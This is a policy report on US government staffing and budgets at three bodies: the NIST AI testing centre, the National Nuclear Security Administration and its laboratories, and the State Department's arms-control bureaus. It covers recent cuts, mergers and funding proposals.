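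### Closer to the White House

In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time the White House removed Burns, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI.

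Nobody has published the three officials' names, so it is unclear whether the centre would lose managers or senior researchers. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The publication halt and the dismissal of Burns make this worry reasonable, although neither proves that anyone altered a test result. NIST's measurements are valuable partly because the agency is separate from politics. A company or foreign government has less reason to trust a test if it suspects that the White House edited the report.

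Others think the centre would gain influence and perhaps money. It had little influence over the most important AI decisions of mid-2026. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome. If the centre's leaders were in the White House, officials might at least read its results before deciding.

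The UK institute also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, but as a whole organisation. If the US centre's leaders go to the White House while their staff stay at NIST, the junior researchers will have fewer experienced people to supervise them. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly to attract experts for tours of duty, but the promised money had not arrived by November, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

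The centre does have a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing new models before release. The White House finalised that framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much authority the framework gives the centre.

### The budget

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. The centre had a $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 and a $10 million loan covering fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. Counting half the loan in each year gives a 2026 budget of about $15 million.

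The UK institute's £66 million a year was worth about $89 million at the May 2026 exchange rate, almost six times $15 million, as Transformer reported. The Associated Press compared the British budget with the $10 million appropriation alone and put the US figure at about one-eighth of the British one, though at that exchange rate it is closer to one-ninth. FAS had estimated roughly one-tenth in 2025.

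The larger figure is the better estimate of what the centre could spend in fiscal 2026, but it includes a loan that ended with the fiscal year on 30 September. Unless other money has replaced the loan, the centre's budget has since fallen by a third, to the smaller figure.

### How many people work there

No official headcount for the US centre appears to be public. The best available evidence is a mid-2026 report in Transformer that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. If that is based on the roughly 100 people usually reported for the UK institute, the US centre had at most about 33. If it also counts the UK institute's policy and operations teams, the US number could be higher.

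The budget provides a separate check on how many people the centre can employ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what it would cost to run the centre properly and put each technical post at about $350,000. It multiplied $195,200, the top General Schedule salary in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent it on nothing else.

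To cover the centre's other expenses, IFP adds 10 percent to staff costs for further overheads, then 10 percent of the new total for contractors and grants and 8 percent for computing. Each post then costs about $454,000, and $15 million pays for 33 people. This matches the estimate from the UK comparison, though the agreement is partly luck. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for the most senior researchers. The centre may also borrow people whom other agencies pay. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is 30 to 40 people, though $10 million alone would support fewer.

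### What a larger centre would cost

IFP priced two larger versions of the centre. The limited version, at $26 million a year, could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, write first versions of standards and warn policymakers about the main risks, but it would have little capacity to work with companies or foreign partners. The full version, at $84 million, could do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. About $25 million of that would go on developing tests and standards, and $14 million on monitoring AI progress and running the tests.

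The table uses IFP's costs per post to estimate how many staff each of the main proposals could fund. The first staff column assumes the whole budget is spent on people, and the second allows for overheads, contractors and computing.

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff, if nothing else is bought | Staff, with other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | 29 | 22 |
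| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan, fiscal 2026 | 43 | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a House bill | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP, limited version | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request, fiscal 2027 | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP, full version | 240 | 185 |

The president requested $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. That would pay for almost exactly IFP's limited version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly AI was improving at cyber attacks.

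FAS proposed a more ambitious centre with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, or between $840,000 and just over $1 million per technical employee. That is more than twice IFP's figure for a post. Building the centre would cost another $155 million to $275 million.

Much of the difference in cost probably comes from security. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and others use secret information about nuclear weapons design. FAS therefore wants the centre to have its own computing facility, cut off from the internet and able to resist attacks by foreign governments. IFP sets aside much less for computing. It also keeps costs down by relying on the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

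The administration could enlarge the centre without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that agency leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that portion. NIST's director would have to cut established programmes at its other laboratories to pay for the increase.

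### Bills in Congress

No statute sets out the centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. H.R. 9363, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

Obernolte himself thinks the centre will need close to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Transformer reports that the sum was lower because House rules prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Both explanations may be true. An earlier draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would also have authorised $100 million,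 but it lost most Democrats' support because it would have limited state AI laws.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Legal status might help recruitment even without a larger budget, since candidates would have less reason to fear that the next secretary will abolish their jobs. By early November the centre appeared to have received neither the extra money nor the legal status.

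Lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer reported that the committee's bill would order a study of the move, and that some members had considered putting the centre in the Energy, State or Defense departments. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that aim can conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of classified work, but a move there could require more of the staff to get security clearances.

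### How fast it could grow

More money would let the centre hire more people, because funding is now its tightest limit, unlike at the UK institute. But other limits would soon constrain hiring more than funding does. The UK institute added just over three technical staff a month between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the US centre would need about eight months to grow from 33 people to the 59 that $27 million would support, and more than four years to reach the 185 in IFP's full version.

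FAS wanted its larger centre to recruit all 80 to 150 technical staff within 18 months. Growing from 33 to 80 would require hiring fewer than three people a month, which seems possible, judging by the British record. To reach 150, the centre would have to hire six or seven a month.

The US centre would probably grow more slowly than the UK institute did. It has no permanent director to approach senior candidates, and it cannot recruit foreign researchers as freely. If Congress suddenly provided $84 million, the centre would have to spend much of it on contractors, computing and other agencies' laboratories for the first few years.

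## The US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 1999. It has fewer than 2,000 federal officials, who set requirements, award contracts and check the results. About 60,000 people at its laboratories, plants and test site do most of the designing, building and maintaining, according to the Department of Energy. Besides its weapons and nonproliferation work, the agency responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies reactors for the Navy.

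### Two layers of staff

Three laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) design the weapons. Four production sites (Kansas City, Pantex in Texas, Y-12 in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina) make the materials and parts and assemble the weapons. An eighth site, in Nevada, runs experiments.

Federal officials at headquarters plan the programmes and manage the budgets. Each site has a small federal field office that monitors safety, security and the contractor's performance. The contractor's fee depends partly on the agency's yearly evaluation. At Sandia, the 2026 budget pays for 82 federal officials to oversee a laboratory of about 14,000 people. Across all the sites, the agency committed more than $18 billion to these contracts in fiscal 2023, or about $10 million for each federal employee.

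The table shows how the federal and contractor workforces have grown. The federal figures are full-time equivalents and exclude naval reactor staff and the agents who transport warheads. The figures for 2025 to 2027 come from the Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses*, and the earlier ones come from GAO. The contractor figures for 2019 and 2022 come from Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), which cites another GAO report.

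| Fiscal year | Federal staff | Contractor staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 1,608 | |
| 2019 | | 52,500 |
| 2020 | 1,685 | |
| 2022 | about 1,800 | 59,400 |
| 2025 | 1,967 | |
| 2026 | 1,846 | about 59,000 to 60,000 |
| 2027 (requested) | 1,992 | |

The best guide to federal staff numbers in 2015 is the legal cap of 1,690 posts. From that baseline, the federal staff grew by roughly a sixth in the decade to 2025, then lost almost half of that growth in a year. Contractor staff grew by about 7,000 between 2019 and 2022 and has stayed near the 2022 level since. GAO has also published a figure of 55,000 contractor staff for 2022, which excludes Savannah River, a site then managed by another part of the Energy Department.

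### What auditors found about the federal staff

For its 2024 audit, GAO compared 13 years of budget requests with the agency's two studies of its workload. It also analysed a decade of hiring and departures, and interviewed officials in the personnel office and the 23 offices whose staff are paid from the main salary budget. GAO did not make its own estimate of how many people the agency needed, but it reviewed the two studies' methods and judged them sound. That review offers some protection against bias, since agencies have an interest in asking for more staff.

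The fiscal 2026 budget supports 1,846 federal staff, 523 (22 percent) fewer than the 2,369 that the 2020 study called for by that year. The agency now projects only 2,014 by 2031, so it no longer seems to be aiming for the study's number.

The number of staff the agency needs may have changed since 2020. The study did not count the staff needed to oversee Savannah River, which the agency took over in 2025. An internal review in 2022 recommended letting contractors make more decisions, which could reduce the federal workload, but GAO thought it unclear whether that would happen.

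GAO gave no agency-wide vacancy rate, but The New York Times' *DOGE cuts reach key nuclear scientists, bomb engineers and safety experts* gave figures for individual field offices. In March 2025 the Los Alamos office had 76 people, about a fifth fewer than the 97 allowed for in its budget for the previous fiscal year. The Nevada office had 67 of a budgeted 82, and the Y-12 office had 84 of 92. Vacancy rates can be misleading because an agency can lower them by abolishing posts. The 2026 budget provides for only 73 people at the Los Alamos office, so the office could have no vacancies with three fewer people than it had in March 2025.

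Federal staff also leave NNSA faster than they leave most agencies. Roughly one in ten left each year in the decade to 2022. Half of them retired, but since 2019 more people have resigned or moved to another agency than have retired. In 2023 the agency expected the share of its staff eligible to retire to rise from 19 percent to 34 percent within five years.

The agency spent only $3.6 million on recruitment, relocation and retention payments over the decade, or about $200 per employee per year. It surveyed people who left, but the results did not always reach their former offices, and one official told GAO that his office had to guess why its staff were leaving.

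The shortage has affected the weapons programmes. An internal review in 2020 found that the agency had too few people to check contractors' technical decisions on two warhead programmes, and that this contributed to the failure of an important electrical component. In 2018 GAO described an independent analysis which found that federal staff on another large project had noticed the contractor's cost and schedule problems too late. The agency eventually cancelled the project, partly for that reason. The agency has about $10 million in contracts for every official, so even a small improvement in oversight could pay for the extra salaries.

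The contractors have had less trouble with staffing. GAO found that the sites it could measure reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing every year, and most came close to 100 percent. Between 80 and 93 percent of outside candidates accepted the contractors' job offers. In fiscal 2022, after more than 10 percent of contractor staff had left in a year, the agency authorised an extra pay adjustment. The share leaving each year then fell to about 8 percent, though resignations were also falling in the rest of the economy.

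### How a weapons scientist learns the work

A physicist cannot learn to design nuclear weapons at a university, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret. New scientists often arrive with an advanced degree in a related subject and learn the rest at the laboratory. They need the Energy Department's highest clearance, which is open only to US citizens, to see weapons design information. They cannot begin training for a critical post until they have that clearance. In 2005, GAO put the length of the training at two to three years.

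The training consists largely of doing the work alongside people who already know it. The agency's own plan for the stockpile says that many of the skills may not transfer from other industries and often require direct experience at the weapons sites. The US has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so staff combine several partial methods to judge whether a warhead would still work. GAO describes the main ones:

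- Scientists use computer models to predict how a weapon would behave, and check the models against records of past nuclear tests.
- They use explosives to compress plutonium, or a substitute that flows like a liquid under the pressure.
- They use lasers and powerful electrical pulses to reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion on a small scale.
- Engineers expose parts to radiation in research reactors to see whether they would survive.

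None of these experiments reproduces a complete nuclear explosion. Before 1992, designers could test their predictions of how a weapon would perform by exploding it underground. Younger designers have never had this kind of feedback. They can read the old test records, but these may not include why an experienced designer distrusted a measurement or thought a small change in a part was harmless. Because the work is secret, they cannot find the answers in academic journals either, and have to ask colleagues who know before those colleagues leave.

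Scientists with nuclear test experience are becoming scarce. One who was 28 at the time of the last US test is now 62. GAO warned in 2005 that almost 40 percent of the critically skilled contractor staff would be at or near retirement age by 2015. The agency plans to spend about $600 million on AI in 2026, which may speed up the modelling, but AI cannot provide new test results.

Training new staff also takes up experienced workers' time. Managers at one contractor had little time to train new hires, so they preferred experienced candidates. Representatives of four of the six contractors said few experienced candidates were available for critical jobs above entry level. The number of people available to teach therefore limits how many newcomers the field can absorb.

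The agency has planned its buildings more carefully than its workforce. In 2024 it listed 46 investments in scientific facilities for the next 20 years, but it collected only initial estimates of workforce costs and never fully assessed them. For fiscal 2027 it requested no money for Academic Programs, which received $100 million the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A Senate committee wants to authorise more than the agency requested. Unless the same work continues under another heading, the cut would reduce support for universities that train future weapons scientists, just as the laboratories take on more work.

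### The dismissals of February 2025

On 13 February 2025 the Energy Department began dismissing probationary employees as part of a campaign led by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to shrink the federal workforce. NNSA's list of about 300 probationary staff included long-serving officials who were on probation because they had recently become supervisors. Some of the others had already worked for the agency as contractors, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey.

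Reports of how many people lost their jobs vary widely. Fortune (2025) put the number at 300 to 400, and The New York Times at more than 300. In a letter to Markey, NNSA (2025) counted 177 termination notices. NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025) reported that some employees heard they had lost their jobs but never received written notice, which may explain the gap. The Energy Department said that fewer than 50 people had been dismissed, which three officials disputed in the Los Angeles Times (2025). The department's figure fits only the number who remained dismissed after the agency rescinded the other dismissals.

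The agency began to reverse the dismissals the next day, after members of Congress complained. It cancelled 150 of the 177 notices, and all 150 people returned, according to Salem (2025), in *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*. The other 27 dismissals stood. The department described the people it had dismissed as mainly administrative and clerical staff. This was true of many of the 27, who included ten programme analysts, but two were engineers. One of those who lost their jobs led the team that enforces safety and environmental standards at the Pantex warhead plant.

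In March a federal judge ruled that dismissals of probationary staff across the government were unlawful. The Energy Department then withdrew its February notices and told the affected employees they would return to their posts (Trznadel, 2025, *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period*). It is unclear how many of NNSA's 27 dismissed employees went back.

The dismissals therefore had little direct effect on staff numbers, but they may have done more harm to recruitment. One employee asked NPR, "why would anybody want to take these jobs?"

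### The resignation offer

The agency lost far more people to a resignation offer than to the dismissals. The government offered federal employees paid leave until September 2025 if they agreed to resign. More than 130 NNSA staff accepted, according to The New York Times, including at least 27 engineers and five physicists or other scientists. Those who accepted included the chief of staff of the office that runs the warhead programmes and the deputy operations manager of the Los Alamos field office. Experienced people are the most likely to accept such an offer, because they can retire or find other work.

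The agency had little power to choose who left. It could exempt a whole category of jobs from the offer on national security grounds but could not refuse an individual. It obtained exemptions for 374 transport agents, 122 naval reactor staff and seven leaders of nuclear emergency teams, but engineers at the field offices could accept the offer. Some of those who left were already close to retirement, but the offer came so suddenly that they had no time to prepare their successors. Former officials said that even a junior employee could need a year of training.

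When NNSA used buyouts in an earlier round of staff cuts in the early 2000s, auditors warned that the buyouts would leave gaps in its skills, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*.

Later budgets show that the cuts reduced federal staffing from 1,967 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 to 1,846 in 2026, a drop of 6 percent. In April 2026 the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that it planned to hire about 100 federal employees (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*). The 2027 budget request would add 146 posts, an increase of 8 percent. That is almost twice the 4 to 5 percent annual growth that officials thought they could manage before the cuts, and fewer experienced staff remain to train new hires.

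NNSA still fared much better than the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office, which lost 409 people in fiscal 2025. 312 of them took buyouts, and about 45 percent of the office's posts are now vacant, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup*.

### The October 2025 furlough

The US government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget. NNSA kept working for almost three weeks, then furloughed 1,400 federal employees on 20 October. About 375 stayed at work, according to a protest letter that House Democrats (2025) sent to the energy secretary. The agency had never furloughed its staff in earlier shutdowns.

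Most contractors kept working because the agency had already given them enough money to last until the end of the month. Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025) reported that the office that transports warheads had enough money to last until 27 October. But by the following week some laboratories were sending workers home too, according to Exchange Monitor's *House Dems “urgently demand” end to furloughs as labs send workers home* (2025).

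The furlough left the sites operating with much less federal supervision. It sent home about 68 federal employees in Nevada. The lawmakers also complained that the Defense Department had kept nearly all its own nuclear modernisation staff at work, but the Navy and Air Force had lost the officials they normally dealt with at NNSA.

The shutdown ended in November. Any lasting effect on staffing is hard to separate from the effect of the resignation offer, because both happened between the same two budgets. A few weeks without supervision may do little damage if nothing goes wrong, but permanently losing an experienced engineer is more serious because a replacement needs a clearance and years of training.

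The contractor workforce has been more stable than the federal one. The Energy Department exempted the laboratories and plants, which hold most of the scientific knowledge, from the cuts of early 2025. This arrangement protects the ability to build weapons better than it protects federal supervision of the contractors who build them.

### Stockpile work and nonproliferation work

Most of the agency's staff maintain, replace or produce US warheads. A smaller group tries to prevent other countries and terrorists from acquiring nuclear weapons, and to respond if they do.

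According to the Congressional Research Service, some staff in the smaller group help other countries remove highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian sites, or protect the material that remains. Others detect smuggling, review exports of sensitive technology, and develop ways to verify treaties and monitor Iran's nuclear activities. Researchers build instruments that can detect secret weapons production or a distant nuclear explosion. Emergency teams protect large public events, such as the 2026 World Cup, from nuclear and radiological attacks.

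For fiscal 2027 the agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons, 35 percent more than the year before, and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, 1 percent more. Within the smaller account, the request would raise spending on counterterrorism and emergency response by 29 percent and cut the nonproliferation programmes by 10 percent. The largest cut, 26 percent, would fall on the programme that secures nuclear material around the world. The agency explained that this programme was still using extra money from 2026. In April 2026 some senators questioned officials about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff.

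NNSA does not appear to publish the number of staff in each group. If its 60,000 laboratory and plant workers were split in proportion to the two budgets, about 5,000 to 6,000 would work on nonproliferation and counterterrorism. The real number could be higher, because the weapons budget also pays for expensive new buildings. Planned growth in federal staff would not correct the imbalance, because the 2027 request assigns the new posts in NNSA's main salary account to nuclear modernisation.

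The two kinds of work also share people and equipment. Someone who knows how a warhead works can better recognise a foreign weapons programme or disable a terrorist's bomb, and the agency's plan for its scientific facilities covers both missions. A large cut to the weapons laboratories could therefore weaken nonproliferation too.

### Whether warhead work reduces risk

The main argument that building and maintaining warheads makes the world safer is deterrence, the idea that a country is less likely to attack if it expects devastating retaliation. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that every power must believe the US has the best nuclear arsenal, and Williams said that the agency deters adversaries through production. The Department of Energy classes nonproliferation as one aspect of deterrence. If the deterrence argument is right, most of the agency's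 60,000 workers help to prevent nuclear war.

The case is strongest for maintaining existing weapons. The US has about 3,700 warheads, and even people who want far fewer have good reason to want them safe from accidents and theft. This work also makes it easier to avoid nuclear tests. At the same hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen pointed out that every energy secretary since the Clinton administration had certified that the US did not need to resume testing. If the experts left and confidence in the warheads fell, a president would have more reason to order a test, and other countries might follow.

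The agency is moving towards new production, which is more controversial. It is running seven warhead programmes at once and wants to reach a rate of 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible. A House bill would raise the long-term target to at least 180 a year by 2050. Supporters argue that the US now faces two major nuclear rivals for the first time, and that its warheads and factories are old. Critics of an expansion can reply that rivals may respond by building more weapons, which would enlarge everyone's arsenals without making anyone safer. President Trump made a similar complaint in February 2025: "Here we are building new nuclear weapons, and they're building nuclear weapons."

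Much of this disagreement depends on whether Russia and China would build fewer weapons if the US did, which nobody can test. It also depends on how much each additional weapon deters. An arsenal of 3,700 warheads may already deter an attack about as well as a larger one would. If so, one more warhead engineer adds little to safety, even if deterrence as a whole has prevented wars.

Nonproliferation work has broader support. Markey and his fellow senators want the US to rely less on nuclear weapons, but they objected to the 2025 dismissals because they feared losing experts in nonproliferation and arms control. People who disagree about deterrence can still support this work, because once a country gives up its highly enriched uranium, nobody can steal it there. But foreign governments must agree to give up the material, and hiring more Americans cannot guarantee that they will.

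## The arms-control bureaus of the US State Department

The State Department negotiates arms-control agreements for the United States and judges whether other countries keep them. The separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) led much of this work from 1961 until the department absorbed it in 1999. The department has reorganised its arms-control experts several times since, most recently in July 2025, when it also laid off about 1,350 people across all its offices. The group is small, with 440 posts in 2004, when the nuclear weapons sites employed tens of thousands of people.

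### What the experts do

Only government officials can negotiate treaties, because treaties bind governments. In 2004, one office chaired the committees where US agencies agreed their positions on three nuclear treaties with Russia, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004). It also represented the department on the commissions where the two countries handled compliance questions. Other experts implemented agreements, and some had just helped dismantle Libya's chemical weapons programme.

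Checking whether another country keeps its promises requires inspectors, instruments and intelligence from several agencies. NNSA's nonproliferation staff develop some of the technology, and the State Department's experts turn the evidence into an official judgement. According to Iran Watch's copy of one such judgement, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2014), the president must by law report on whether the US and other countries have kept their commitments. The department's verification staff draft the report. An independent analyst can study satellite photographs and publish an opinion, but cannot see the classified evidence or question the other government in a treaty commission.

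### From an independent agency to three bureaus

The Kennedy administration created ACDA to research, monitor and carry out arms-control agreements. It had an early part in the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later worked on the main agreements limiting US and Soviet nuclear weapons. Although the agency was independent, reviews in 1989 identified problems with its personnel management, and GAO's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* later found that it still had no formal training or advancement programmes for its career staff. It had also not reassessed how many people it needed.

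Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in a 1998 law, and the State Department took over its work in April 1999. The department created one bureau for arms control and another for nonproliferation, both under a new under secretary. Congress soon added a third, for verification and compliance, which ACDA had also handled in a separate bureau, according to *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control.

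The department left many of the old offices largely unchanged, partly to make the move easier for staff. It kept the nuclear treaty office almost intact because it expected a major negotiation with Russia on the START III treaty. That negotiation never happened, and the office gradually shrank by half.

### The 2004 inspection

Five years after the absorption, the department's inspector general found that all three bureaus had divided the work badly. The nonproliferation bureau had too much to do, while some people in the arms control bureau were embarrassed at how little they had. US representatives who had once negotiated in Geneva for months at a time now spent only a few weeks a year there, but the arms control bureau still paid about $590,000 a year for its own drivers in the city.

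The arms control bureau had 102 authorised posts, 15 of them vacant. Nine of the Washington posts were for diplomats, who move between assignments during their careers, but diplomats held only two of them. Most of the other posts were for career civil servants. The inspectors thought more diplomats would bring useful experience of negotiation and particular regions. They also criticised the bureau for having no strategic plan for its mix of staff.

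The law that founded ACDA allowed the bureau to use excepted hiring for people with "special technical expertise". The inspector general questioned the bureau's use of this power to hire generalists who seemed to have no such expertise. In 2000, several senior officials lost their posts when new assistant secretaries arrived, and some had skills so specialised that the department struggled to place them elsewhere.

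Staff complained to the inspectors mainly about the structure of the bureaus, not a lack of resources. The inspector general therefore recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, and said the change would need no extra people or money.

### The 2005 merger and its effect on staff

The department carried out the merger between July 2005 and March 2006. It also enlarged the verification bureau, which took over the implementation of nuclear treaties with Russia. Congress had made its acceptance conditional on moving some offices there. GAO's *State Department* (2009) compared the posts in all the affected bureaus before and after the merger:

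| Type of post | October 2004 | November 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Career civil servants | 313 | 307 |
| Diplomats | 48 | 43 |
| Contractors | 30 | 40 |
| Staff on loan, interns and others | 48 | 44 |
| Not yet assigned to a service | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 440 | 434 |

Between 2004 and 2008, the number of posts barely changed, but more of them were empty. Vacancies rose from 10 to 17 percent of civil-service posts and from 17 to 28 percent of diplomatic posts. These rates imply that the number of civil servants and diplomats in the bureaus fell by 11 percent, from about 322 to about 286. The ten extra contractors offset less than a third of that loss.

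GAO's auditors also interviewed everyone on the panel that ran the merger and reviewed internal emails, staff complaints and data on departures. They compared the process with eight practices common in successful mergers, such as consulting employees and setting measurable goals. The department had generally followed one, partly followed two and neglected the other five.

The loss of expertise was clearest in the office that oversaw US dealings with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials told GAO that the office had lost 9 of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation, which limited its ability to monitor the IAEA's technical aid to other countries. In fiscal 2006, 12 percent of the merged bureau's civil servants left, compared with a departmental average of about 8 percent. In a bureau of around 200 civil servants, the difference is only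 about eight people, but losing a few specialists can seriously weaken an office of 14.

Much of the damage seems to have come from how the department managed the merger. The panel began with four political appointees and no career officials. It chose acting office directors without competition and passed over several experienced people, and some staff suspected political motives. It also asked employees which jobs they wanted before writing the job descriptions. Eleven employees sent a memorandum asking senior officials to suspend the process until there was a full staffing plan.

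The personnel bureau had completed a workforce study in September 2004, in anticipation of a reorganisation, but the panel never received it. Panel members said the under secretary had not used data from the department's staffing model because the merger would add no posts and would remove some long-vacant ones. This reasoning did not address the main problem, that some offices had too much work and others too little. A 2006 review found that three former nonproliferation offices were still overloaded.

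GAO could not prove that the merger caused every departure. The department was also sending diplomats to Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, which explains some of the vacancies. GAO mainly concluded that the department could not show whether the merger had worked, because it had never defined success.

The Obama administration moved several offices from the merged bureau to the verification bureau in 2010. Four years later, the State Department's Office of Inspector General told both bureaus to write multiyear workforce plans. Its *Inspection of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation* also called for a study to ensure that only federal employees did work reserved for the government. The office now lists these recommendations as implemented.

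### The 2025 merger and layoffs

In April 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced a plan to cut the department's US-based staff by 15 percent and combine the two remaining arms-control bureaus. The new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation began work in July. The under secretary also became responsible for counterterrorism, drug enforcement and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with hostile uses of AI and other technologies.

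On 11 July the department laid off about 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 diplomats. The Dispatch reported that, with earlier resignations, the department would lose about 3,000 of its 18,000 domestic employees. PBS's *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan* quotes Rubio's explanation that "if you close the bureau, you don't need those positions". Closing a bureau removes the need for its positions only if its work also ends, and the merged bureau kept most of its predecessors' duties.

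It is unclear how many of those laid off worked on arms control. One of them was a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who managed nonproliferation programmes worth more than $50 million, and who described the experience in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The national security journalist Laura Rozen reported that the department had dismissed the whole Office of Multilateral Nuclear Affairs. Officials had named an office with almost the same title among those that lost the most expertise in the 2005 merger.

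The department gave laid-off civil servants 60 days' notice and diplomats 120, according to FEDweek. It later found that it needed more experienced people. In October 2026 it was recruiting mid-career diplomats from outside, but the employees it had laid off were having little luck getting rehired (Heckman 2026, *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*). By then, the most senior rank of diplomats had shrunk from about 1,200 people to 725 (CBS News, *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*).

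### When a treaty ends

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, told senators the next month that the treaty could not be extended again because the Biden administration had used the only permitted extension in 2021. *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026) also argues that the treaty was out of date because it covered neither China's weapons nor Russia's shorter-range ones.

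An expert on a treaty knows its counting rules, its inspection procedures and the arguments behind its wording. Much of this knowledge loses its everyday use when the treaty ends. Other skills, such as understanding how missiles work or how Russian negotiators bargain, remain valuable if the department has work that needs them. After the US withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the office responsible for it moved on to missile defence. The nuclear treaty office had no obvious next task in 2004, and its staff felt that their skills were being wasted.

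Nonproliferation experts depend less on treaties between the US and Russia, because they have work every year whether or not Russia wants to negotiate. The conventions banning chemical and biological weapons are still in force, and the new bureau also reviews exports, vets visas and negotiates agreements on civilian nuclear power. According to DiNanno, the bureau sent foreign governments more than 100 requests to stop shipments that could help others build illicit missiles.

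Cutting treaty experts saves money, but demand for them can return quickly when a new negotiation begins. A senior official told GAO that the 2005 merger had reduced the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to 4 in one, which he considered a success. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, about four years after the merger was complete. The cut may not have harmed those talks, since the verification bureau had taken over some of the treaty work.

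Keeping the other 18 people would not have been expensive. The Institute for Progress estimates a cost of $350,000 a post for technical staff at the AI testing centre. At that rate, the 18 would cost about $6.3 million a year today, and the under secretary's bureaus now have a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion. Keeping experts occupied is harder. In 2004 the arms control bureau was losing young staff, who apparently saw more interesting work and better prospects elsewhere.

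The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the US government has lost its "pre-negotiation capacity", including trained people and their professional relationships. In the same month, the association reported that China, Russia and the US were to discuss reducing nuclear risks. If those discussions lead to formal negotiations, the State Department will need people who can draft verification terms for three countries, which New START never required.

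### The arguments for and against merging

Supporters of a single bureau argue that it prevents duplication and conflicting advice. At a 2004 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the US, and foreign delegations had to guess whose position counted. Rival bureaus also sent the department's leaders competing memos, and had to withdraw and rewrite some of them. In 2025, two bureaus still had offices for biological weapons and multilateral nuclear affairs, according to *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans* (Schwartz and Wier, 2025). Schwartz and Wier, both former officials who worked on nonproliferation, supported the merger but thought that funding and staff would matter much more than the number of bureaus.

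DiNanno says the two bureaus were often at odds before the merger and now work together. He cites as evidence the new bureau's first six months, when one civilian nuclear agreement took effect and officials finished negotiating five more. But the president had ordered a push for such agreements, so separate bureaus might have completed them just as quickly.

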